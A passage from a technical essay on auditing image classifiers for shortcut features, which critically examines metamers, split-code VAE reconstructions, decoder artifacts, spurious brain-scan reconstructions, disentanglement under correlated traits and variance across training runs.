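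On handwritten digits, a $z_2$-classifier had an error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39%. The part of the code that the network wasn't using therefore contained enough information to identify the digit. Ordinary training permits this because cross-entropy encourages label information in $z_1$ but doesn't penalise a second copy in $z_2$. The two copies may come from different features. If $z_1$ relies on a shortcut and the shortcut disappears, the core feature may still be in $z_2$, where the classifier can't use it.

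Jacobsen and colleagues added a penalty for the second copy, which they call the independence cross-entropy loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p_\theta(y \mid z_1) \;+\; \log q_\phi(y \mid z_2)\big]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss. In the second, $q_\phi$ is a classifier that takes $z_2$ as input and trains alongside the network. Training adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to predict the label from $z_2$ as well as possible, while adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ to make that prediction fail. A further term fits $z_2$ to bell curves, which encourages the two parts to be independent.

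With this loss, the logits were as accurate as before (0.38% error), and replacing $z_2$ changed the handwriting but not the digit. The error of the $z_2$-classifier rose to 27.7%, and Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they had removed most of the label information from $z_2$. That seems too strong, because a classifier that picks the right digit out of ten 72.3% of the time is far better than guessing. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, $z_2$ must still have held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify a digit, if all digits are equally common. Jacobsen and colleagues also prove that the logits keep all the label information under certain changes in the data, but the proof assumes that $z_2$ holds no label information. An auditor who looked only at the metamers would have seen digit and handwriting cleanly separated, and missed the label information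 still in $z_2$.

### One pixel that encodes the label

To test the loss on shortcuts, Jacobsen and colleagues made shiftMNIST, which adds a second clue to each handwritten digit. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left border encodes the digit. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture. For the shifted test set, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

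| Network | Training loss | Error without the pixel (%) | Error with random textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network | Cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network | Independence | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The ResNet made no errors on the training data in either version. Removing the pixel barely changes how an image looks, but doing so raised the ResNet's error from 0% to 73.8%. Once the textures were random, the ResNet could hardly recognise digits, and its error was close to the 90% or so expected from guessing.

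Jacobsen and colleagues report improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but this compares their invertible network with the ResNet, so it includes the effect of the invertible design. The loss accounts for 22 points in the pixel version and 14 in the texture version. The remaining errors are very high for a task as easy as reading digits.

If a classifier used only the border pixel, the shortcut in shiftMNIST, it would give the same output for any digit shown with the same border pixel, so its metamers could be clear digits. Most metamers are much harder to interpret.

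### What a network throws away

In *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, Bradshaw (2026) uses a counting argument to explain why metamers exist. Suppose a smooth function $f$ turns $n$ input numbers into $m$ outputs. Keeping the outputs fixed imposes $m$ equations on $n$ unknowns, so around a typical input the solutions form a surface with $n - m$ dimensions. For the 224-by-224 image and 1,000 logits, that is 149,528 dimensions. Any smooth classifier with fewer outputs than inputs has metamers, even one that never makes a mistake, so their existence is not evidence of a fault. An auditor has to examine what they look like.

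Bradshaw also separates two kinds of invariance that are easy to confuse. For changes that add some pattern $v$ to an image, we can write them as

$$N(x) = \{v : f(x+v) = f(x)\}, \qquad S = \{v : f(x+v) = f(x) \text{ for every } x\}$$

The *null fiber* $N(x)$ contains the changes to the image $x$ that leave the classifier's output unchanged. The *stabilizer* $S$ contains the changes that leave the output unchanged for every image, and it is often much smaller. When an auditor says that a classifier ignores a trait, they mean roughly that changes to that trait belong to $S$. A metamer, which is a different image that produces the same output as $x$, shows only that one change belongs to $N(x)$.

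Part of $S$ can be calculated directly from the network's weights. The first layer multiplies the image by a matrix $W_1$. If $W_1 v = 0$, adding $v$ to any image leaves every later number in the network unchanged. A first layer with 100 units that takes a 784-pixel image as input has at least 684 such independent directions. Li and Short, whose work Bradshaw describes, replaced an image's component along these directions and produced an unrecognisable picture that the network classified the same way.

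An audit would have the best possible proof if adding a suspected trait changed images only along directions that never affect the classifier. The classifier would then ignore the trait on all images, and nobody would have to judge a sample by eye. But many image classifiers may have no such directions. For example, the first layer of ResNet-50 turns the 150,528 numbers of an image into about 800,000, so it doesn't have to lose any information.

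Bradshaw goes further, claiming that for a ReLU network, whose units replace negative values with zero, $N(x)$ consists of exactly these directions at every input. That is true of linear functions but not of ReLU networks in general. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$. Here $W_1$ loses nothing, yet $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 2)$ both give 4. The claim also contradicts the counting argument, which shows that $N(x)$ has to be large even when $W_1$ loses nothing.

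An experiment with molecules shows that an input can belong to $N(x)$ by accident. Bradshaw trained two networks to predict a molecule's energy from the coordinates of its atoms, using the same design and training data but different random starting parameters. He then looked for rotations of a molecule that left the first network's prediction unchanged. The gradient gives the directions in which a small rotation has almost no effect on the prediction, and a few steps of Newton's method correct the error that builds up over a larger rotation.

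The first network's predictions for the rotated molecules typically changed by about $10^{-12}$ electronvolts, which is effectively zero. The second network's predictions typically changed by 401 electronvolts, about as much as for a random rotation. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its energy, so a network that had learned the physics would ignore every rotation. These two hadn't learned it, and each ignored its own arbitrary set of rotations. Both predicted poorly, with test errors of around 336 electronvolts, so better networks might have more ignored rotations in common.

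### Metamers of ordinary networks

The largest study of what metamers look like to people is *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023). They start from random noise and adjust it by gradient descent until the activations it produces at a chosen layer match those of a photograph. Starting from noise avoids favouring any class of object, and they add nothing to make the result look natural.

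Because the search gives only an approximate match, a metamer had to meet two conditions to be accepted. Its activations had to resemble the photograph's far more closely, on three measures, than those of two random training images resemble each other. The network also had to put the metamer in the same class as the photograph.

People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. For the latest layers of ten standard networks, recognition fell to near chance and many of the images looked like noise. Participants' mistakes had no reliable pattern, so the images did not seem to suggest some other object. Metamers of speech-recognition networks also sounded like noise.

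Feather and colleagues tested several possible causes. Networks trained without labels gave equally strange metamers. So did networks trained on stylised images to rely less on texture, so reliance on texture can't be the whole explanation. Adversarial training made the metamers much easier to recognise, but training with random disturbances of the same size did not. Even with adversarial training, metamers from late layers were harder to recognise than photographs.

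Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. The other networks could not recognise most of the metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across all the networks, the metamers that people recognised were largely the ones that other networks recognised. They conclude that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and that the task doesn't require ignoring it, which fits Bradshaw's result with molecules.

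If so, searching for an image that matches several networks at once should remove the peculiarities. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) does this by switching to a different network every few steps of the search. The resulting metamers can look natural and recognisable even for late layers, while those of single networks remain unrecognisable. In an audit, however, matching other networks could hide a shortcut that only the audited classifier uses, because such a shortcut is also a peculiarity.

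*MAME* describes the opposite inference, from what metamers have in common to what the system is sensitive to. This works if people can see what the metamers share. If a photograph of a dog and a patch of apparent noise produce the same activations, they must share something that the network detects, but people can't tell what it is by looking at them.

### Images as different as possible

A search that only matches activations may stop at an image quite close to the original. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, look for images that are as different as possible but still excite a chosen unit. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, has two objectives:

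$$\text{maximise } \lVert a^{\kappa}(x) - a^{\kappa}(x_{\text{ref}}) \rVert \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{minimise } \lvert a_u(x) - a_u(x_{\text{ref}}) \rvert$$

Here $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference image, $a^{\kappa}$ is the list of activations at a middle or deep layer $\kappa$ (or the pixels), and $a_u$ is the activation of the chosen unit. A pretrained generator makes 50 candidate images at a time from codes of 4,096 numbers. An evolutionary algorithm ranks them on both objectives, keeps the best 30%, and uses them to produce the next set. A run of 500 rounds takes about two minutes. The algorithm doesn't need gradients, so an auditor who measures distance in pixels needs only the classifier's outputs.

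They applied it to 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, one unit per class. Each unit's reference was an artificial image made to activate it as strongly as possible. The new images differed more from the reference, pixel by pixel, than two ImageNet photographs typically differ from each other. The unit's activation fell by 34% on average.

Tausani and colleagues call a unit invariant even when it has lost a third of its activation, because they compare its response with its responses to real photographs. Their target was the strongest response to any of about 1.2 million ImageNet images, and most of the new images produced responses in the top 0.1% of those to natural images. The unit therefore still responds as if the object were clearly there. This definition is reasonable but weaker than a metamer's. It constrains only one of the classifier's 1,000 outputs, so the classifier's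 prediction might change.

The visible differences between the images depended on where distance was measured. Maximising distance in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. In a middle layer it changed texture and colour, and in a deep layer it changed the viewpoint or the number of objects. These differences are more useful to an auditor than noise, though this is partly because the generator learned from natural images.

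Tausani and colleagues tested recognition by making new images from photographs in 12 categories and showing them to 25 people for a twentieth of a second each. People recognised the images from the adversarially trained network more often than those from a standard one, but the difference shrank with depth. The adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise in deeper layers, while the standard network's were easiest to recognise when the distance was measured in the deep layer.

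Feather and colleagues found that a standard network's metamers become *less* recognisable when they are made from deeper layers, so Tausani and colleagues made metamers from the same photographs for comparison. The table shows how often other standard networks recognised the deep-layer images of each kind. Random guessing would be correct 8% of the time.

| Network the images came from | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
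|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 31% | 78% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 99% | 72% |

The two methods rank the networks in opposite orders. This is partly expected, since a metamer keeps the deep layer's activations fixed and Stretch-and-Squeeze changes them as much as possible. But the standard network's metamers also hardly matched the original better than another photograph of the same category would have. Their activations were an average distance of 357 from the original's, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart, so the 31% is little evidence about true metamers. The adversarially trained network's metamers matched much better, and the corresponding distances were 8 and 239.

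### What a strange metamer proves

One view is that a strange metamer reveals a real fault in the classifier. Two images that people would put in different classes have the same logits, so the classifier isn't computing what people compute, and this can't be an artifact of a decoder. Ordinary test images may never reveal the fault. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of classifying points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. A classifier that measures the radius from the first 99 coordinates and ignores the last can classify all the test points correctly. But changing only the last coordinate can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. The classifier will misclassify such points if they occur in deployment or an attacker makes them.

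The same example also supports the other view, that we can learn little about natural images from a strange metamer. A typical coordinate of a point on the outer sphere has magnitude about 1, but this construction needs a last coordinate of nearly 10. Random data would practically never contain such a point. Jacobsen and colleagues' recombined images are guaranteed to follow the distribution of real images only if $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent.

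Evidence from ordinary networks also favours the second view. Feather and colleagues tested 26 networks on two standard benchmarks of corrupted photographs and line drawings, and found no significant correlation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it performed (−0.16 and −0.17). If strange metamers were a sign of trouble with unusual images, networks with more recognisable metamers should have done better.

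Very different images can produce the same logits, yet Teterwak and colleagues reconstructed detailed pictures from logits. They could do this because their generator had learned to produce natural-looking images. Logits narrow down the choice a great deal among such images, though they rule out very little among all possible arrangements of pixels.

For an audit of shortcuts, the second view matters more, because the auditor wants to know what the classifier does with photographs. Taken as a whole, the difference between two metamers doesn't change the classifier's logits, but individual traits within it can. Suppose a metamer looks like a 3 but has the logits of a 7. The digit classifier was wrong on only 0.39% of test images, so an ordinary 3 almost never gets the logits of a 7. The metamer must therefore differ from an ordinary 3 in some way that viewers overlook. The classifier does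 respond to the digit's shape, but this hidden difference cancels the shape's effect.

Jacobsen and colleagues also show that one image can illustrate two opposite faults, depending on which image it is compared with. The metamer looks different from the 7 but gets the same output, which makes the classifier seem too insensitive. It also looks the same as an ordinary 3 but gets a different output, which makes the classifier seem too sensitive.

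A search over pixels can add hidden patterns of this kind, so the metamers it produces are poor evidence that a classifier ignores a particular trait. An auditor can instead search a large collection of unedited photographs for pairs with nearly equal activations. The activations will rarely match exactly, and the photographs in a pair usually differ in several traits, so the auditor needs many pairs in which the trait being tested differs and the other differences vary from pair to pair.

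## Errors that come from the generator and the sampling

Partial reconstructions depend on random numbers and a decoder, whereas an auditor can look at a metamer without a decoder. Either the random numbers or the decoder can make a trait stay constant or vary across reconstructions for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

### Traits the decoder leaves out

In shiftMNIST, one border pixel decided most of a ResNet's answers. A VAE may have little reason to draw such a pixel. Suppose a mark changes the brightness of one pixel by $d$ in half of the images, and the decoder assumes the same spread $\sigma$ for every pixel. If the code doesn't record the mark, the decoder does best by drawing the average brightness, which is wrong by $d/2$ every time. This costs

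$$\frac{(d/2)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{d^2}{8\sigma^2}$$

nats of log-probability per image. Recording the mark adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats to the Kullback–Leibler penalty. If $\sigma = 1$ and the pixel changes from black (0) to white (1), recording it saves only 0.125 nats, so the VAE does better without it. If $\sigma = 0.1$, recording it saves 12.5 nats and is worthwhile, but for a faint mark with $d = 0.1$ the saving is 0.125 nats again. The decoder of Yang and colleagues learns a separate spread for each pixel, which helps with marks on pixels that otherwise hardly change.

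The classification loss can make $z_1$ encode a mark even when reconstruction alone would not. The decoder may still not draw the mark, because the classifier reads the mean code $\mu(x)_1$, while the decoder is trained on random draws from the cloud around that mean. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of $+0.1$ for images with the mark and $-0.1$ for images without it, and the cloud has a spread of 1. The classifier can multiply the coordinate by 100 and read the mark perfectly. The decoder could guess correctly from a single draw only 54% of the time. When the auditor later gives it exactly $+0.1$, the best decoder under squared error draws the mark at 50.5% of full strength, compared with 49.5% for $-0.1$, a difference nobody would see. Storing the mark this way adds only 0.005 nats to the penalty.

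Auditors can look for omissions by giving a generator the true features of a picture and seeing how much of the picture comes back. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024) call this a recovery check in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*. They ran it on the layers of VGG19, a 19-layer image classifier, with three ways of generating the image. Adjusting the pixels directly recovered the picture reasonably well up to about the 11th layer. Adding a weak assumption about what images look like extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. An auditor who had only the first method might have concluded that the 13th layer discards detail that it actually keeps.

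The recovery check for a divided VAE is to reconstruct originals with and without the trait, keeping both halves. If the trait doesn't come back, we can't conclude anything from its absence in the partial reconstructions. Even if it does, the decoder might be getting it only from $z_2$.

Yang and colleagues suspect that their chest X-ray VAE failed to capture some features in this way, lowering the accuracy of the $z_2$-classifier. It averaged 59.9%, compared with 85.0% for an ordinary classifier. That gap probably overstates how much the VAE reduced accuracy. The ordinary classifier was only 10.3% accurate in its worst group, so its average depended heavily on the shortcut. A method with no generator, which trains a second classifier with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, averaged only 64.2%.

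Freezing the encoder and retraining the decoder on the mean codes may help, because the decoder then receives the same numbers as the classifier. If the suspected mark is small, the auditor can also train a decoder to reconstruct only the region around it, so that the rest of the picture no longer dominates the loss.

### Traits the decoder adds

A decoder can also draw a trait that the code doesn't contain, because the trait was common in its training images. Some of the clearest evidence comes from attempts to use brain scans to reconstruct what people see. A volunteer in an fMRI scanner looks at a picture, a regression model called the translator turns the recorded activity into features of an image network, and a generator turns those features into a picture. The recorded activity corresponds to the classifier's activations in an audit.

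Shirakawa and colleagues tested two such systems, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, which generate pictures with text-to-image diffusion models. Both had produced impressive results on the Natural Scene Dataset, a large collection of scans. On a second dataset, whose test pictures came from categories absent from the training set, their pictures still looked realistic but were much less accurate. Even when the volunteer had seen a plain geometric shape, the systems produced a realistic picture that looked very different from it. An older method, which searches for an image with matching features, produced faithful pictures on both datasets.

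The researchers then shuffled the recorded values for each voxel (a small volume of the brain) among the test pictures, so the data no longer contained any information about which picture the volunteer had seen. They generated five images for each picture and kept the one most similar to the true picture, as the StableDiffusionReconstruction team had done. Some of the results were still convincing. The published images are selected examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

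Choosing the best of several samples would be just as misleading in an audit. If a code contains no information about the blue square and the decoder draws one 13.5% of the time, five samples will include at least one square in $1 - 0.865^5 \approx 52\%$ of cases.

The dataset made the task easier than it looked. Each volunteer contributed about 30,000 brain samples, but the text features of the pictures fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis. The test pictures belonged to the same groups. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a group out of training, the translator often assigned none of that group's pictures to the right group. They also tested whether the predicted features were closer to those of the true picture than to those of any of 8,859 training pictures. The success rate was close to 0% for features from CLIP, a network that gives matching images and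 captions similar codes, and moderate for features from the middle layers of VGG19.

Part of the reason is algebraic. A linear translator predicts

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i m_i\, y_i,$$

where the $y_i$ are the feature vectors from its training set and the weights $m_i$ depend on the scan. It can only mix features it has already seen, and if these fall into a few groups, so will its predictions. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse* and think that nonlinear translators may be even more prone to it. In simulations with a fixed amount of data, translators trained on few groups never recognised a new one, but those trained on enough groups recognised new ones as well as old ones. The number of groups they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of feature dimensions. For an audit, this suggests training the generator on varied images, since more images of the same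 kind may not help.

A popular score hid the problem. It asks whether a prediction is closer to the true picture than to one other test picture. Suppose the test set has $k$ equally common categories, and a system compares pictures from different categories correctly with probability $q$ but can only guess within a category. Its expected score is

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{k}\cdot 0.5 + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)\,q.$$

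With $q = 1$, the score is 75% for two categories and 98.75% for 40, although the system still can't distinguish one giraffe from another.

According to *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), the less the output depends on the brain signal, the closer it gets to the generator's typical image for the inferred category, and a control run without a signal can reveal this. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) points out that genuine and spurious reconstructions look equally realistic, so realism can't distinguish them. In its worked example, a genuine reconstruction passes a hard identification test about 90% of the time, compared with about 1% for a spurious one.

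Classifiers are easier to study than brains because their activations contain no measurement noise and the auditor can feed every sample back into the classifier. But at deep layers the generator still fills in most of the image.

A decoder can also add the same invented trait to every image. In *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Slavutsky, Beker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CelebA faces, a third of them with glasses, and removed information about glasses from one part of the code. When they decoded faces from that part alone, every face had faint "pseudo-glasses", presumably because the decoder had averaged over faces with and without glasses. An auditor who looked only at reconstructions of people with glasses would conclude that this part of the code holds the trait.

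Here, comparing the samples with originals that lack the trait would expose the error. An auditor can also copy the shuffling test. Swapping the kept halves among photographs shows how often the decoder draws the trait when given a realistic code from another photograph. Shuffling each coordinate separately, as Shirakawa and colleagues did with voxels, also destroys the combinations of values that describe a face. If the trait is equally common in the original samples and both kinds of shuffled samples, the kept halves do not determine it.

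### Pairs of halves that don't occur in real data

Replacing half of a code with an unrelated half creates pairs that follow the distribution $p(z_1)\,p(z_2)$. Real images follow $p(z_1, z_2)$. The two are the same only if the halves are independent:

$$p(z_1, z_2) = p(z_1)\,p(z_2).$$

ColoredMNIST violates this condition if the halves separate colour from digit. Suppose $z_1$ holds only colour and $z_2$ holds only whether the digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9). Both traits follow the label, with low digits usually red and high digits usually green. The colour matches the label in 90% of images and the digit group matches it in 75%. Colour and digit group therefore match *each other* when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

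$$0.90 \times 0.75 + 0.10 \times 0.25 = 0.70.$$

If the labels are equally common, 35% of the images are red low digits, 35% are green high digits, and red high digits and green low digits make up 15% each. Recombined codes contain all four combinations equally often. The next table shows what happens when both traits follow the label more closely.

| Colour matches label | Digit group matches label | Unusual combinations in training images | Unusual combinations in recombined codes |
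|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| 95% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 99% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the third row, half of the samples require green low digits or red high digits, which together make up one training image in fifty. Suppose the auditor keeps the colour of a green 6 and replaces $z_2$. If the decoder can't draw a green 2, it might draw a green 7, and high digits would seem to come from $z_1$. Or it might draw a red 2, and $z_1$ would seem not to hold the colour.

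When two traits are correlated in the data, training can't make the halves independent without mixing the traits. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves this for models like the VAE, whose reference distribution treats all coordinates as independent. If such a model gives each trait its own coordinate, it will generate all combinations of the traits, including ones that are rare or absent in the data, so it can match the data perfectly only by mixing them.

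Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) show in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that this problem remains even when every training example is labeled for both traits. Their example has two traits with a correlation of 0.8 and noisy measurements of each. They compared three linear models that predict each trait from its own part of the code by testing them on data where the traits were uncorrelated.

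| Requirement on the two parts of the code | Variance explained, correlated data | Variance explained, uncorrelated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| Independent | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Independent once either trait is known | 90.9% | 90.9% |

With no requirement, the model used each trait to help predict the other, which stopped working when the correlation disappeared. Requiring the parts to be fully independent gave worse results on both datasets, because independent predictions can't match correlated traits. The last requirement allows only the dependence between parts that comes from the traits being related. It worked equally well on both datasets, but it requires labels for the traits, which an auditor looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

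In ColoredMNIST, colour and digit are independent once the label is known, so taking the new $z_2$ from images with the same label would produce realistic pairs. But the same-class bias from the blue-square example would make the digit seem to depend on $z_1$, even if $z_1$ held only colour.

A decoder can sometimes draw unusual combinations correctly, though. Träuble and colleagues trained a model on pictures of simple 3D objects in which size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, and it could reconstruct combinations of the two that had zero probability in the training data. The decoder in the blue-square experiment also drew squares on people with various hair colours, although only blond people had them in the training data. A square in the corner is probably easy to combine with any face because it doesn't overlap with the hair. Traits that share the same pixels, such as a digit's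 shape and colour, may be harder to combine.

If ordinary reconstructions of photographs with the unusual combinations fail, the auditor should not rely on samples that need the same combinations.

A strong penalty during training doesn't guarantee that the coordinates are independent either. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, compared the mean codes of VAEs with codes sampled from the distributions around those means. In general, stronger penalties made the coordinates of the sampled codes less correlated but those of the mean codes more correlated. The exception was a method that directly penalises correlations between the means. Partial reconstructions keep the mean code, so an auditor should test the means for dependence.

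### Traits stored in both halves

Chroma-VAE's loss doesn't stop $z_2$ from storing a second copy of what $z_1$ holds. Slavutsky and colleagues found the same problem in two similar models, DIVA and CCVAE.

The samples then depend on what the decoder does when the two copies disagree. Suppose both halves record the blue square perfectly, and a random half indicates a square 13.5% of the time. The table shows how often squares appear in samples, first for originals with a square and then for originals without one.

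| When the decoder draws a square | With $z_1$ kept | With $z_2$ kept |
|---|---|---|
| If either half indicates one | 100% / 13.5% | 100% / 13.5% |
| Only if both halves indicate one | 13.5% / 0% | 13.5% / 0% |
| If $z_2$ indicates one | 13.5% / 13.5% | 100% / 0% |

The first decoder makes the duplication obvious, because the square is constant whichever half the auditor keeps. With the second, the square seems to be in neither half unless the auditor compares the two kinds of original. The third is the worst for an audit, because the samples look exactly as they would if $z_1$ contained no information about the square, even though the $z_1$-classifier may depend entirely on the square.

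The auditor can test which rule the decoder follows by combining the $z_1$ of a photograph that has a square with the $z_2$ of one that doesn't, and then doing the reverse. If squares appear in both sets of samples, that suggests the first rule, while their absence from both suggests the second. If squares appear only when $z_2$ comes from the photograph that has one, the decoder could be following the third rule, or $z_1$ might not record the square at all. To tell these two explanations apart, the auditor has to examine the code without the decoder.

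Slavutsky and colleagues designed their own model, DISCoVeR, to prevent duplication. Each training example has a condition label $y$, such as the treatment a cell received. One part of the code, $s$, should hold what all conditions share, and the other, $w$, should hold what depends on the condition. Leaving out the Kullback–Leibler penalties, training solves

$$\max_{\text{encoders, decoders}}\;\min_{g}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x \mid s) + \log p(x \mid s, w) - \log g(y \mid s)\big].$$

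The first two terms reward reconstructing the example from $s$ alone and from both parts together. The last term uses an adversary $g$, a classifier trained to predict the condition from $s$ while the encoder is trained to make it fail. Rewarding reconstruction from $s$ alone keeps the encoder from defeating the adversary by leaving $s$ empty.

They tested this on 20,000 points from a rolled-up sheet. Each point's label indicated which half of the sheet it came from, but 30% of the labels were wrong. They estimated the mutual information between the two parts of the code at 0.423 for DIVA, 0.254 for CCVAE and 0.004 for DISCoVeR. CSVAE, an older method that also uses an adversary, scored lower still, at 0.002. But when a classifier predicted the labels from CSVAE's reconstructions, its accuracy was 18 percentage points away from the ideal classifier's, compared with 1.1 points for DISCoVeR.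 So a low estimate doesn't show that the model has put the right information in each part.

Another test used coloured digits, where each digit appeared once without its red channel and once without its green channel. Images decoded from $s$ alone should all have the same colour. Every method did about equally well when the labels were correct, but only DISCoVeR consistently produced a single colour when some were wrong. Shortcuts resemble the case with wrong labels, because a shortcut doesn't match the label in every image.

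DISCoVeR has one weakness that matters for audits. In practice, its adversary receives the image decoded from $s$ rather than $s$ itself, which Slavutsky and colleagues found easier to train. They acknowledge that the image may contain less information than $s$. If the decoder leaves out a faint mark, the adversary can't detect it, and the mark can stay in $s$. Their low estimate on the rolled-up sheet was computed from the codes themselves, so the adversary seems to have missed little there, but that dataset did not consist of images.

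The auditor also has to choose the condition. If it is the class label, the adversary removes from $s$ everything that predicts the label, including the core feature. This could make a study of the $z_1$-classifier cleaner, but it wouldn't separate the shortcut from the core feature. Conditioning on the shortcut would separate them better, but someone would have to know the shortcut and label it.

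### More than one way to divide the code

Even a perfect decoder and unlimited data don't determine which traits belong together. Suppose one coordinate $a$ controls the thickness of a digit and another, $b$, controls its slant, and both follow independent standard bell curves. Now define

$$u = \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{a - b}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The variables $u$ and $v$ also follow independent standard bell curves. A decoder that first converts them back into $a$ and $b$ produces the same images with the same probabilities. But if an auditor keeps $u$ and replaces $v$, both thickness and slant will vary, each with about half its usual variance. With the original code, $a$ and $b$, the auditor could keep one trait and vary the other.

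Locatello and colleagues proved a general version of this. Any set of two or more independent coordinates with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new coordinate depends on every old one while their overall distribution stays the same. A method that uses only images can't tell these versions apart. The result applies to arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that it doesn't account for the structure of real data. With suitable assumptions built into the model, training might still recover the natural division.

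Chroma-VAE also has class labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. A division that removed all label information from $z_1$ would increase the classification loss. But the labels don't determine where a trait unrelated to them goes, such as the direction a person is facing. If that trait stays constant when $z_1$ is kept, it may have ended up in $z_1$ by chance.

Correlations between traits make the natural division harder to find. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on simple synthetic images, mostly with two correlated traits. When object size and viewing angle were strongly correlated, models typically used one coordinate for the two changing together and another for deviations from that pattern. On a measure where higher scores mean the two traits are harder to separate in the code, the strongest correlation scored 0.38 and the weakest 0.13, compared with about 0.09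 for uncorrelated pairs. The effect was much smaller on the other two datasets, where the largest differences were 0.17 compared with 0.13 and 0.20 compared with 0.16.

Labels for the two traits helped. With 100 labelled images, Träuble and colleagues fitted a regression that converted the two mixed coordinates into estimates of size and angle, and the score fell from 0.38 to 0.17. With 10,000 labels, it fell only to 0.15. The simple version of this correction can fail for traits with no natural order, such as colour categories, or if more than two coordinates are mixed. An auditor can use such a correction to interpret a code, but a classifier that reads the corrected code is a different classifier from the one under audit.

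Pairs of images helped even more. Träuble and colleagues trained models on pairs that differed in one trait, without labeling which one, and the models often separated the traits perfectly, even when the pairs followed the correlation. If an auditor suspects a particular shortcut, they can make pairs by editing, for example by pasting a square onto a copy of each photograph. If the shortcut is unknown, consecutive video frames might work, as long as only a few things change between them.

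But if two traits are perfectly correlated, pairs from the same data can't help, because no pair differs in only one of them. Yang and colleagues used such training data in their benchmark of digits joined to clothing, where the digit always matched the garment. Their samples looked right. When they kept the $z_1$ of one image, the digit was always a 1, and when they kept $z_2$, the garment stayed the same while the digit varied. The $z_2$-classifier was 73.8% accurate in its worst group, compared with 0.61% for an ordinary classifier.

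That success depends on the model's tendency to store simple features in $z_1$, which happened to suit the task. The same training images would fit equally well with a task in which the digit was the core feature and the garment was the shortcut. They also can't show whether a classifier has learned the digit, the garment or both. The researchers could find out only because they had test images with the missing combinations. An auditor without such images, or a way to create them, can't tell which features the classifier has learned.

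### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random parameters and processes the images in a random order, so two runs with the same settings can divide the code differently. To measure this effect, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each setting, and scored how well each model separated the traits. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in the scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. In many cases, the seed made a run with a bad setting score higher than a run with a good one.

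They also found that reconstruction error and the other scores available without labels did not reliably identify good runs. An auditor looking for an unknown shortcut has no labels for it either, and keeping the run with the cleanest separation would be tuning by eye again.

These models received no class labels, so the 41% may not carry over to a divided VAE. Yang and colleagues' accuracy tables don't include the spread across training runs, so it is unclear how stable their partial reconstructions are.

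If an auditor repeats an audit by retraining the whole divided VAE, the $z_1$-classifier changes too, so a trait may be constant in one run and vary in another because the two classifiers learned different features. When auditing a deployed classifier, the auditor can instead freeze it and retrain only the generator. The activations are then identical in every run, so any difference beyond sampling error comes from the generator.

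A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. If one of five generators reliably draws glasses for people who wear them and not for similar people who don't, the activations must contain something that distinguishes the two groups, even if the other four generators don't use it. If none of the five draws glasses, the activations may still contain that information. If each generator missed it independently with probability 0.4, all five would miss it only about 1% of the time ($0.4^5 \approx 0.01$). But generators with the same design and training images tend to make the same mistakes. If the loss gives too little weight to a single pixel, a new seed won't change that, so at least one of the generators should have a different design or loss.

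For a claim about a training procedure in general, each run counts as one observation, no matter how many samples the auditor makes from it. If the shortcut is constant in all of five runs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that this happens in at least 55% of runs, since $0.55^5 \approx 0.05$. Showing with the same confidence that it happens in at least 90% of runs would take 29 runs without an exception.

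## Finding shortcuts nobody has named, and what human viewers notice

Almost every check so far tests for a feature the auditor already suspects, such as the blue square. An auditor with no particular feature in mind has to find it by looking at the reconstructions.

Finding a shortcut nobody has named is much harder. The viewer first has to notice that something stays the same across a row of blurry faces in which almost everything else changes. They then have to describe it precisely enough for someone else to score. "Looks older" and "has less contrast" might fit the same samples, but they lead to different tests. Finally, the viewer has to judge that the classifier shouldn't depend on the trait, which takes knowledge of the task.

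### Ranking the dimensions of a code

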